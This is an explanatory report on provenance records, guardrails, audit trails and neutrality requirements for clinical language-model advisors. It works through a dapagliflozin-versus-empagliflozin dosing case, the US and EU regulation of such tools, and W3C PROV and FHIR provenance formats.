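# Provenance Records, Auditable Guardrails and Neutrality Constraints for Clinical Language-Model Advisors

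## What a clinical language-model advisor is and why its advice needs records and limits

A clinical language-model advisor (an advisor, for short) is a computer system that suggests diagnoses, tests or treatments to a clinician or a patient. It writes its suggestions with a large language model, a program that developers train on a large amount of text to continue almost any passage plausibly, one fragment of a word at a time. A doctor types a question in ordinary language, often with details of the patient, and gets back a few paragraphs of prose. The best-known American product of this kind is OpenEvidence. A University of Toronto product review, *OpenEvidence* (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026), describes how it takes general clinical questions and details of a case and returns answers with references. The review also notes that the company's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, calls the product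 a search engine and not an "answer engine", on the ground that every reply comes with sources.

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical language models by how much each system may do. Some only explain ("What is MRI?") and give no advice about any individual. Others restructure information, such as by pulling the medication list out of a discharge note. Decision-support systems recommend something for a particular patient but take no action, while supervised agents also draft an order and queue it for a human signature. An advisor is a decision-support system. A tool that names a drug for a patient the doctor has just described fits this category, whatever its maker calls it. The paper treats the hazards as cumulative. Decision-support systems share the simpler systems' problems of invented facts and sources only loosely tied to claims,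 and add others, chiefly inconsistent reasoning and unequal treatment of patients.

### Who uses advisors, and for what

The first large study of real use, *Clinician Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Information Platform* by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues, appeared in the medical journal JAMA on October 15, 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), the study covered 952,008 verified US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, who sent OpenEvidence about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026, an average of about 285 each. Monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period. Physicians within ten years of graduation used the platform most relative to their share of the workforce.

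A third of the physicians' questions concerned treatment and management, and fewer than one in seven concerned diagnosis. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that clinical decision making as a whole accounted for 51.9 percent of queries. Jena and colleagues had a language model sort the questions by purpose, so the accuracy of these shares depends on how well the model sorted them. The share of questions outside the clinician's own field ranged from 35 to 88 percent across specialties and was highest among emergency physicians.

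Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network, which published the study, licenses content to the platform. Jean Gabriel Jeannot (2026), a Swiss physician, reports both ties in his summary, *OpenEvidence : qui l'utilise, pour quelles questions et avec quels risques ?*. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital led the work with federal funding. A commercial interest matters less for a count of questions than it would for a claim of accuracy, and the researchers make no such claim. They did not measure whether the answers were right or whether patients did better.

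Jeannot points out that most published evaluations of medical language models test diagnosis and examination questions, whereas physicians mostly ask about treatment, where the reliability of the answers remains largely unknown. He also sees a danger in the questions physicians ask outside their specialty. A cardiologist can spot a bad answer about heart failure, but a dermatologist asking the same question is more prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong.

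Advisors are also moving closer to the point at which doctors prescribe. On December 4, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reported that OpenEvidence was offering hospitals free systemwide deployment with a connection to the electronic health record, the software in which staff keep patients' notes, results and orders. A connected advisor may no longer need the doctor to type in the relevant facts. Because hospitals don't pay for the service, it is also fair to ask who funds it.

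### One patient and two drugs

An invented case illustrates these concerns. A 68-year-old has heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, which means the heart's main chamber pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat. The patient does not have diabetes and has never taken an SGLT2 inhibitor. These drugs make the kidneys pass more glucose into the urine, and they also reduce deaths and hospital stays from heart failure. The doctor wants to start one and asks an advisor which to choose. The candidates are dapagliflozin (sold as Farxiga in the United States and Forxiga in Europe) and empagliflozin (Jardiance).

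Much depends on the patient's kidney function, which doctors gauge by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). They get the eGFR from a blood test and express it in mL/min/1.73 m², with lower numbers meaning worse function. The patient's eGFR is 38 in version A of the case and 22 in version B, and everything else is the same.

A drug's label is the official prescribing text, which the manufacturer writes and a regulator approves. The current US label for dapagliflozin, FDA's *FARXIGA (dapagliflozin) tablets, for oral use*, dates from June 2026. It gives the heart-failure dose as 10 mg once daily for patients with an eGFR of 25 or above and recommends against starting the drug below that. The US label for empagliflozin, Boehringer Ingelheim's *JARDIANCE (empagliflozin tablets), for oral use* (2026), gives the same dose, and its sections on indications and dosage contain no kidney threshold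 for heart failure. The corresponding EU document for empagliflozin, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) *Summary of Product Characteristics*, advises against starting the drug at an eGFR below 20. EMA's threshold for starting dapagliflozin is 25.

| | Dapagliflozin | Empagliflozin |
|---|---|---|
| US dose for heart failure | 10 mg once daily | 10 mg once daily |
| Lowest eGFR for starting, US label | 25 | No figure for heart failure in the indications and dosage sections |
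| Lowest eGFR for starting, EU label | 25 | 20 |
| Lowest eGFR for blood-sugar control in type 2 diabetes, US label | 45 | 30 |
| Version A, eGFR 38 | Can start | Can start |
| Version B, eGFR 22 | Advice against starting | Can start |

So the labels do not distinguish between the two drugs in version A, but they do in version B. The row on blood-sugar control does not apply to this patient. An advisor that uses its diabetes limit by mistake will wrongly rule out dapagliflozin in version A, because 38 is below 45, and empagliflozin in version B, because 22 is below 30. In either version, it could support the mistake by citing a real sentence from the drug's label.

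Two details of the dapagliflozin label matter when turning it into a rule. The eGFR threshold of 25 applies only to starting the drug, so a patient whose eGFR falls to 22 while already taking it may continue at 10 mg. The label also does not list low eGFR as a contraindication, which would rule the drug out entirely. A doctor could still choose dapagliflozin in version B, but would need a reason.

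### From question to answer

Suppose the doctor types, "Which SGLT2 inhibitor should I start?" The advisor needs the patient's data, from the doctor's message or the health record. If the record holds an eGFR of 38 from March and one of 22 from yesterday, the answer depends on which one the software uses, and using the older value could lead to an error.

The next step is retrieval. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model before it writes. Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, describe a careful version that first translates the doctor's words into a standard medical vocabulary, because "MS" may stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve). It then searches a curated library that records each item's authors, date, type and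 strength of evidence. For the heart-failure patient, a good search would return the dosage sections of the two labels and a current treatment guideline.

The software then assembles one long text for the model. The text begins with the operator's instructions, which the doctor normally never sees. These might tell the model to cite a source for each claim or to mention the hospital's preferred drugs first. The retrieved passages, the patient's data and the question follow. Anything in this text can affect the answer, including a line that a sponsor has paid for. Researchers can test whether a drug advertisement placed there changes the recommendation.

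The model generates its answer from this text. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. Submitting the same case twice can therefore produce different wording and occasionally a different drug. The model also draws on its training, and nothing in the answer marks which parts came from the retrieved label and which from training. Ye and colleagues describe models that pass retrieval tests while still mixing in prior knowledge. Alu and Oluwadare want to prevent this by having the model reason only over verified sources. However, their design has no prototype, and telling a language model to ignore its training doesn't guarantee that it will.

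Before the doctor sees the draft, separate programs may check it and let it through, change it, block it or send it to a person. The screen then shows the answer with its references, which may not support the sentences they follow. A well-built system records each step as it happens.

### What older systems made easy

Hospitals used computers to advise on prescriptions long before language models. Unlike language-model advisors, these older systems followed explicit rules written by people. For example, a rule might show a warning if the order is a new start of dapagliflozin and the patient's latest eGFR is below 25. A pharmacist can read that rule, compare the number with the drug's label and work out what the system will do for any patient. Alu and Oluwadare call such systems intrinsically auditable because anyone can retrace the path from input to recommendation. A rule can be wrong, but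 it produces the same error every time, and whoever finds the faulty line can correct it.

When a rule fails, it usually does nothing, either because the eGFR is in a scanned letter from another hospital or because no rule writer foresaw the doctor's question. A language model can handle both cases, which is much of its appeal. But nobody can inspect the model and find a rule about dapagliflozin, because its behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings. If a doctor asks it to explain an answer, it generates more text, which may not match the calculation that produced the answer. Records and limits built around the model therefore have to provide whatever assurance the rules used to give.

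### Provenance, guardrails, audit trails and neutrality

Suppose that in version B the advisor recommends dapagliflozin, the doctor prescribes it, and a pharmacist objects and asks where the advice came from. A provenance record is a structured account of the data, sources, software versions and people that produced one recommendation. Here it would include the eGFR the advisor used, the date of the blood test, the passage the advisor retrieved and the edition of the label it came from. The edition matters because labels change. For example, the June 2026 revision of the Farxiga label changed the sections on missed doses and genitourinary infections, so an answer from May was based on different text. Alu and Oluwadare propose logging every update to the library so that an auditor can see what it contained on the day of the advice.

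The pharmacist may also ask whether the system should have let the answer through. A guardrail is a check outside the model's text generation that can pass, change, block or escalate an answer. The old dapagliflozin rule could serve as one, because it is a readable rule that can inspect an answer after the model has written it freely. Its reliability would still depend on the data it receives. If it had received the March value of 38, it would have passed the answer while working exactly as its author intended.

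To find that out, an investigator needs to know what happened and in what order. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events and decisions from which an outsider can reconstruct the episode: the new blood result at 9:10, the question at 9:14 with the old value still attached, the guardrail's pass, and the doctor's click. A provenance record covers how one recommendation was made, while the audit trail also covers what people did with it. The doctor's memory is a poor substitute. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which Scarampi and colleagues at University College London scanned the brains of 36 young adults looking at pictures. When the researchers promised a reminder at the test, the participants' brain activity looked much as it did when they had been told to forget. Viewing pictures in a scanner is very different from working on a busy ward, but doctors who expect the computer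 to store the answer may likewise remember little of it.

Version A raises a different difficulty. The patient could take either drug, so recommending either one has sound sources and breaks no rule, and a complete audit trail will show nothing wrong. Suppose the advisor recommends dapagliflozin in 95 of 100 such cases. The hospital may have put that drug on its formulary, its list of preferred medicines, and told its doctors so. A declared formulary is a permitted influence, a factor that may properly change the recommendation, as kidney function is. Or the manufacturer may be paying the advisor's operator, or the brand may have appeared more often in the training text. A neutrality constraint is a stated requirement that a named factor, such as sponsorship, must not change the recommendation. It concerns whose interest the advice serves. No single answer can show a breach, so an auditor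 has to decide beforehand which influences are legitimate, then look across many answers or submit the same case with and without the suspect factor.

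## Finding out which records and disclosures the law requires

An operator may want full provenance records and audit trails for its own protection, but how much the law requires depends on who uses the advisor, what it produces and where its maker sells it. In the United States, most of the maker's duties depend on whether the advisor counts as a medical device.

### When an advisor is a medical device in the United States

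The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exemption. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding. The current version, dated January 29, 2026, replaced one issued three weeks earlier.

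The exemption covers only recommendations to health professionals. If the 68-year-old with heart failure asked an advisor the same question at home, that advisor would be a device. FDA does not review every device before sale, because it has policies of not enforcing device requirements against some low-risk software.

Whether an advisor that doctors use counts as a device also depends on what data it takes in. Software that analyzes medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing, remains a device. A single laboratory result does not make the advisor a device, so it may use the patient's eGFR. It may also use the ejection fraction if it reads the figure in a cardiologist's report, but not if it measures it from the ultrasound images itself.

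The exemption also requires software to offer a doctor options, which can be a ranked list, rather than issue a specific treatment directive. Under the 2026 revision, however, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option if only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In version A of the case, either drug would do, so an advisor that lists both fits the exemption, but one that names only dapagliflozin falls outside the 2026 policy on a literal reading. In version B, the US labels leave only empagliflozin, so naming it alone is arguably acceptable.

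### The independent-review test

The last condition of the exemption is the one that bears most on records. The maker must intend the clinician to be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on the software. FDA recommends that the software or its labeling give the following information in plain language:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the data the software needs, and how good those data must be
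- how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it rests on and how it performed in validation studies
- the relevant facts about this patient, including anything missing or unexpected

FDA also wants the clinician to be able to identify the underlying sources, such as a guideline with its date or version. In version B, a good screen would show the eGFR of 22 with its test date, flag the older value of 38, and link to the dosage section of each drug's current label. The doctor could then compare 22 with 25 without having to trust the model.

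One of FDA's examples of software that fails its test is close to what an advisor does. The software ranks depression treatments for a doctor by analyzing outcomes in a database of clinical studies. It states its purpose and shows which patient data it used, but it fails because the doctor cannot get the full study reports, and because it does not identify the studies that best match the patient or show the warnings in the drug labels. In an example that passes, software for cancer drugs also gives the basis of its ranking. FDA assumes that a clinician in an emergency has no time to review anything, so software for urgent decisions remains a device however much it discloses.

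This test is hard to apply to language models. FDA mentions AI only briefly, as one of several possible methods. It suggests showing how the software applied its logic to the patient, but a language model's own explanation cannot reliably show this. A maker that rents its model from another company may also know little about the training data. Showing the patient's values beside the exact source text partly addresses the explanation problem, but not the lack of information about training data.

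The maker decides whether its advisor meets the test and does not have to file anything with FDA to qualify for the exemption. FDA's recommendations concern what the doctor can see while using the advisor, so an advisor could display everything on FDA's list, store none of it and still qualify.

### The federal label for AI tools, and its removal

A second set of American rules applies to electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification program for this software. The program is formally voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. In its HTI-1 rule, ONC (2024) added criteria for decision support.

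From January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool had to give users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists them, and they include who built and paid for the tool, the data it learned from, its known risks, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools. The definition of a predictive tool was broad enough to include a language model that recommends drugs. The duty applied when the tool came as part of certified software (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026), so a doctor using an independent website did not get this information.

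The HTI-5 rule removes both requirements. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, lists the rule's publication date as October 28, 2026 and its main effective date as December 28, 2026, so the source attributes remain a federal requirement for only a few more weeks. After that, a hospital that wants them will have to ask for them in its contract. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to do this and to ask again with every model update.

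The remaining federal rule on decision support, under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, requires hospitals and practices that receive federal health funds to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision-support tools use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. An advisor that reads eGFR plausibly counts as such a tool, because laboratories calculate eGFR from age and sex, and the standard equation also included race until 2021. The rule doesn't require any particular record, but a hospital without one would struggle to show that it had made any effort.

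### What the health-privacy law makes hospitals log

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main American health-privacy law. Its Security Rule requires hospitals, practices, insurers and their contractors to record and examine activity in any system that contains or uses identifiable electronic health information. The rule clearly covers an advisor connected to a hospital's records. If a doctor types only "68-year-old, heart failure, eGFR 38" into a website, the question may not identify anyone, so the rule may not apply.

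This audit-control requirement is the nearest thing in American law to a general duty to keep an audit trail, but its purpose is to show who looked at a patient's data, for example by recording that a certain doctor's account opened the patient's chart at 9:14. The rule lets each organization choose which events to record. It does not require the hospital to store the advisor's answer, the retrieved passages or the model version. Policies and other required documentation must be kept for six years, but the rule does not explicitly include ordinary activity logs in that requirement.

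Certified record software must also be able to produce audit reports. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the HTI-5 proposal would have dropped that criterion. According to the investment newsletter *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), the final rule kept every privacy and security requirement.

### "Ideological neutrality" in federal purchasing

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking includes factual accuracy and admitting uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Memorandum M-26-04, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in December 2025, requires agencies to write these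 principles into their contracts. Agencies must also obtain basic documents from the vendor, such as an acceptable-use policy and a card describing the model or system, and users must have a way to report bad outputs.

These rules apply to a clinical advisor if a federal agency buys it, as the Department of Veterans Affairs might for its hospitals. Treating Medicare patients does not make a private hospital a federal buyer. Even in a veterans' hospital, the rules would have little effect on how an advisor chooses between dapagliflozin and empagliflozin. A preference for one brand is not an ideological judgment in any ordinary sense, so an advisor could meet the neutrality principle while steering doctors toward a sponsor's drug. The truth-seeking principle might rule out false statements about either drug, but in version A the advisor can favor one without saying anything false.

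### The European Union

European device law has no exemption for advice that a clinician can check. In 2017, in a case brought by the French trade body Snitem, the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. An advisor that compares a patient's eGFR with a drug label does much the same. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions generally belongs to class IIa or higher. The maker then needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organization that national authorities designate.

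That assessment also involves the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs a notified body. American companies that sell in the EU have the same duties as European ones. Three articles of the Act matter most for an advisor.

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot risks, monitor the system after sale and oversee its operation. The article lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so the maker of an advisor must decide what counts as an event. Other articles require the maker and the hospital to keep the logs they control for at least six months. If an investigation into this patient's prescription began in month eight, the logs could already have been lawfully deleted, unless another law required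 longer storage.

Article 13 requires the maker to give the hospital instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. They must also explain how to collect and interpret the logs. These requirements overlap much of the American source attributes, but they do not require the maker to name whoever funded the tool.

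Article 14, on human oversight, requires the maker to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. The hospital also has a duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

Makers can follow one procedure for both laws. The AI Act lets them include its documentation in the technical file that device law already requires, and the notified body checks both. The new element is Article 12's requirement to log a system's operation event by event, which the Medical Device Regulation does not explicitly require.

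None of the three articles applies to advisors yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the AI Omnibus regulation. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, as August 2, 2028. The date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including software for triaging emergency patients, is December 2, 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay partly to a wish to have technical standards and guidelines ready before the duties begin. Systems already on the market before their date have a grace period until their design changes significantly, so a frequently updated advisor could lose that protection quickly.

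The change of date may not be the last change to the Act. In December 2025 the European Commission separately proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. A maker planning for 2028 should check the status of that proposal.

Some duties already apply. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general application date of August 2, 2026 did not move. Since then, the maker of an advisor that talks to patients has had to make sure patients know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also widens the legal basis in EU data-protection law for some of the data processing needed to detect bias. This should make it easier to check whether advice changes with, say, a patient's ethnicity.

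### The argument over lighter rules

ONC's case for dropping the source attributes is mainly practical. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the program's 60 criteria and revises seven more. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, welcomed several of the changes but was still studying the text.

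FDA revised its own guidance for similar reasons. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes complaints that the 2022 version imposed conditions with no basis in the statute and so held back useful software. FDA issued the revision on January 6 without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of that size.

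Most commenters on HTI-5 opposed removing the label. Some argued that its real readers were the hospital staff who buy AI tools and check their safety, not doctors at the bedside. This is a good reply to ONC's evidence, which concerns doctors. ONC's appeal to FDA is also weak for advisors, because FDA's device rules don't cover an advisor that passes the independent-review test. But Nonalgorithmic cites no evidence that the labels, which were in force for less than two years, led hospitals to reject bad tools or spared patients harm.

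Nonalgorithmic supports the case for records with an example from a Medicare pilot, in which AI systems screen requests for treatment before Medicare agrees to pay. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and the figure rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians reversed more than half of the AI's non-approvals. The vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials. The public learned this because the government had kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued to get them. Approving payment is a different task from advising a doctor, but the example shows how a record of human corrections can reveal a pattern that no single decision would.

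A similar argument is under way over generative AI in medical devices. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper, which creates no duties but drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Provider groups want FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance because, they say, developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports matching the rules to a device's independence and the harm a wrong answer could do, but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). It also wants the rules to leave out software that is not legally a device, which would include many advisors for doctors.

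### Duties, records and gaps

The table lists the main duties as of early December 2026. The last three rows cover records and limits that an investigator would want but none of these rules requires. Advertising and kickback laws may restrict a sponsor's payments, but they do not require an operator to show that its advice is neutral.

| Duty | Whom it binds | Record that would satisfy it | Status |
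|---|---|---|---|
| US independent-review test | Makers of advisors for clinicians who want the device exemption | Display or labeling with inputs, dated sources, method, validation and missing data | In force; no duty to store what the clinician saw |
| US device rules | Makers of advisors for patients, and of others outside the exemption | Design and validation files, complaint records, reports of serious injuries | In force; FDA does not enforce them for some low-risk software |
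| US source attributes (HTI-1) | Developers who supply predictive tools in certified record software | The 31-item label and risk-management records | Ends December 28, 2026 |
| US nondiscrimination rule | Hospitals and practices with federal health funds | No set form; a list of tools that use race, sex, age and similar inputs, with steps taken | In force |
| HIPAA audit controls | Hospitals, practices, insurers and their contractors | Log of activity involving identifiable data, with evidence that someone reviews it | In force |
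| US procurement principles | Federal agencies and, by contract, their language-model vendors | Acceptable-use policy, model or system card, user guidance, feedback channel | In force for federal purchases only |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Makers | Technical file, clinical evaluation, monitoring after sale | In force |
| EU notice that the user is dealing with AI | Makers of advisors that talk to patients | The notice itself | In force since August 2, 2026 |
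| AI Act, Article 12 and storage of logs | Makers; hospitals for the logs they control | Automatic event logs, kept at least six months | From August 2, 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Makers | Instructions for use with accuracy, risks and limits | From August 2, 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 and staffing of oversight | Makers and hospitals | Design documents showing how staff can override the system; list of trained overseers | From August 2, 2028 |
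| Storing the exact prompt, retrieved passages, model version and answer | Nobody by express rule | None | Article 12 may cover part of this from 2028 |
| Telling the patient that the doctor consulted an advisor | Nobody under the rules above | None | No date set |
| Showing that sponsorship or brand familiarity does not change the advice | Nobody | None | No date set |

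## Recording where a recommendation came from

Because the law leaves these gaps, an operator that wants to explain its advice later must choose what to record, but it can use an existing format. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general model for describing where things come from. Health Level Seven (HL7), which sets standards for health data, has adapted that model for patient records.

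### The W3C model

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes the history of a thing in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a blood result or one edition of a drug label. An activity, such as retrieving passages or drafting an answer, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. Running software can be an agent, so the record can list both the doctor and the language model as agents.

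Because an entity has "fixed aspects," a thing that changes can count as more than one entity. In W3C's example, someone drives a car from Boston to Cambridge, and the car in Boston and the car in Cambridge can count as two entities. The Farxiga label before and after its June 2026 revision is likewise two entities, so a record that names only "the Farxiga label" does not identify which version the advisor read.

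Seven relations connect these elements:

| Relation | What it links | Example |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity to an entity it took in | Drafting the answer, to the eGFR result |
| wasGeneratedBy | An entity to the activity that produced it | The answer, to drafting |
| wasInformedBy | An activity to an earlier one whose output it used | Drafting, to retrieval |
| wasDerivedFrom | An entity to another that affected it | The dose in the answer, to the label's dosage section |
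| wasAssociatedWith | An activity to a responsible agent | Drafting, to the language model |
| wasAttributedTo | An entity to a responsible agent | The label, to its manufacturer |
| actedOnBehalfOf | An agent to the agent that delegated the work | The advisor's software, to its operator |

A record can also name the plan, or set of intended steps, that an agent followed. W3C treats plans as entities because they change over time and need their own history. The operator's standing instructions to the model fit this description.

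The difference between "used" and "wasDerivedFrom" matters most for an advisor. In W3C's example, an artist mixes a paint that never reaches the canvas. The painting process used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. Software can establish use by logging every passage it gives the model. Derivation also requires that the passage affected the answer, and W3C does not specify how to determine that.

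### Putting the record in the patient's chart

Hospital systems increasingly exchange data through HL7's FHIR standard, which divides a health record into small structured units called resources, such as a laboratory result or a care plan. HL7's *Resource Provenance* defines a resource that describes how other resources came about. Its "target" field points to what an activity produced, "entity" to what went into it, and "agent" to whoever took part. Other fields give when the activity happened and when it was recorded.

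Few of these fields are mandatory. In FHIR release 4, on which HL7 bases its AI guidance, a valid record needs only a target, a recording time and an agent. A record could meet the standard by naming an answer, a time and a piece of software, while omitting the eGFR and both drug labels. References to documents must be unambiguous and include a version number where versions matter, but the documents need not remain available, so an operator should keep a copy of each passage.

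Each Provenance resource covers one activity, so an answer that took several steps needs several resources. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), a software company's notes on HL7's AI work, describes a team that does this for dictation, saving its speech recognition output with a separate Provenance record before passing the text to the next AI step. If a dictated eGFR of 38 reached the advisor as 30, an investigator could tell which program had made the mistake.

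HL7's guidance for AI, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, requires a short label on every resource that AI produced or changed in any way, while the fuller Provenance record is optional. The label does not indicate how much the AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result. HL7 also warns that AI may have been involved even if there is no Provenance record. The guide shows where to put, in a Provenance record, the model's name and version, the prompts, the patient data, any reference material and the human reviewer. It also has a place for a model card, which describes who made the model and what data they trained it on.

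The guide is still a draft, and HL7 has removed several experimental codes since it went to ballot. According to Health Samurai, the guide's contributors were aiming in August 2026 to publish a first edition for trial use. A maker that adopts the guide now will probably have to revise its software.

A Provenance record needs a resource as its target, and an answer shown on a screen without being saved is not a resource. In HL7's complete example, the AI's output includes a care plan, which the chart already stores. An advisor's operator would have to save each answer as a document and link any resulting prescription to it.

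### What to record, and why

The record should hold every patient value the software sent to the model, along with each value's test date and the time the software read it. A reviewer can use these to check whether the value was old and whether a newer result had already arrived.

The record should also show which data are missing. *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) describes a test in which software assessed 30 patient records for dengue, malaria and influenza. When the software treated findings that had been measured but were negative or only partly encoded as if nobody had measured them, its recommended actions changed in 20 of the 90 assessments, and ten recommendations for urgent review disappeared. An advisor's record should distinguish "no diabetes" from "no information about diabetes".

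The record should include the exact text, section, edition and date of every retrieved passage, even those the answer does not cite. Suppose the advisor wrongly rules out dapagliflozin in version A by applying the diabetes limit of 45. If the search returned only the diabetes passage, the operator should fix the search. If it also returned the heart-failure passage, the model applied the wrong one, and a better search would not help.

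The record should include the model's version because suppliers update their models, sometimes several times a year. It should also include the settings that control randomness and the version of the search software. When a version turns out to be faulty, the hospital will want to find every answer it produced. HL7 gives an example of such a search, which returns the problematic model's output and excludes that of an unaffected model.

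The operator's instructions can alter every answer at once, so the record should store their full text along with a version number. A version number alone is useless if the operator later overwrites the file. HL7 provides a document type for prompts and points out that they may contain patient data, so they need the same access controls as the chart.

For each rule, the record should give the rule's version, the value it tested and the result. An entry that reads only "passed" would hide the use of an outdated eGFR in version B.

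The reviewer's entry should record what that person did. HL7's examples list the human as a "verifier", but a doctor who clicks "accept" after four seconds has verified very little. An entry such as "opened the answer at 9:15, accepted at 9:17" helps others judge how thorough the review was.

HL7's guide has a place for every item on this list except commercial content. A sponsored passage or paid instruction would be stored in the prompt with nothing to mark it. The record should identify any such text and who paid for it. If there is none, the record should state that this was checked, because an empty field could also mean that nobody checked.

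Doctors have less information about where advice came from when patients got it from an advisor they used at home. Xie, Liu and Liu propose in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* that such advice should come with the platform's name, its data sources, the dates those sources cover, the uncertainty of the advice, and an explanation of how the platform uses and keeps the patient's data. Nobody has yet tested their framework in practice.

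### A record for version A

Suppose that in version A, with an eGFR of 38, the advisor lists dapagliflozin first and empagliflozin second. A compact record might look like this, with invented times and version numbers:

| Field | Entry | Place in the W3C model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Start dapagliflozin 10 mg once daily, or empagliflozin 10 mg once daily. Full answer saved December 3, 2026, 9:15 | Entity (the FHIR target) |
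| Patient data | eGFR 38, sampled December 2, read December 3 at 9:14. Reduced ejection fraction, cardiology report of November 12. No diabetes and no earlier SGLT2 inhibitor, chart read at 9:14 | Entities used |
| Passages cited | Farxiga US label, June 2026, heart-failure dose and starting limit of 25. Jardiance US label, 2026, heart-failure dose. Copies saved | Entities used |
| Passages retrieved but not cited | Farxiga US label, June 2026, blood-sugar limit of 45. Copy saved | Entity used |
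| Model and configuration | Model version 4.1, randomness setting 0.2, search index of December 1 | Agent, with its settings |
| Instructions in force | Operator's instructions, version 12, full text saved | Plan |
| Hospital formulary | December 2026 list, no preference between the two drugs | Entity used |
| Rules applied | "Warn on a new start of dapagliflozin if eGFR is below 25", version 3: tested 38, passed | Separate activity |
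| Commercial content | Software checked the full text sent to the model against the list of sponsors: none found | Separate activity |
| Reviewer | Prescribing doctor: opened the answer at 9:15, chose dapagliflozin at 9:17 | Agent (FHIR "verifier") |

In FHIR this would become several linked Provenance resources, one for each activity. A pharmacist who questions the prescription can compare 38 with 25 and open the right edition of the label. The row for cited passages records only that the answer refers to them. Checking whether they support the answer is a separate step.

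### Ways of connecting advice to its sources

How much such a record can explain depends on the advisor's design. In the simplest design, the model writes its answer and a second step finds sources to attach to it. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with having the model cite as it writes. The comparison used four general datasets covering open questions, long documents, scientific citation and fact-checking. Nearly every method ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model far weaker than those now in use.

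Systems usually found more of the expected sources when they attached them after writing than when they cited during writing. On one set of open questions, the most elaborate methods found 75 percent when attaching sources afterwards and 37 percent when citing during writing. On the fact-checking set, citing during writing scored higher for correctness, at 94 percent against 75, but found only 27 percent of the expected sources against 74. Human reviewers judged that citations were invented or came from outside the reference collection in 37 percent of cases when the system added them afterwards and in 41 percent when it cited during writing. Supplying retrieved documents improved both approaches more than anything else did.

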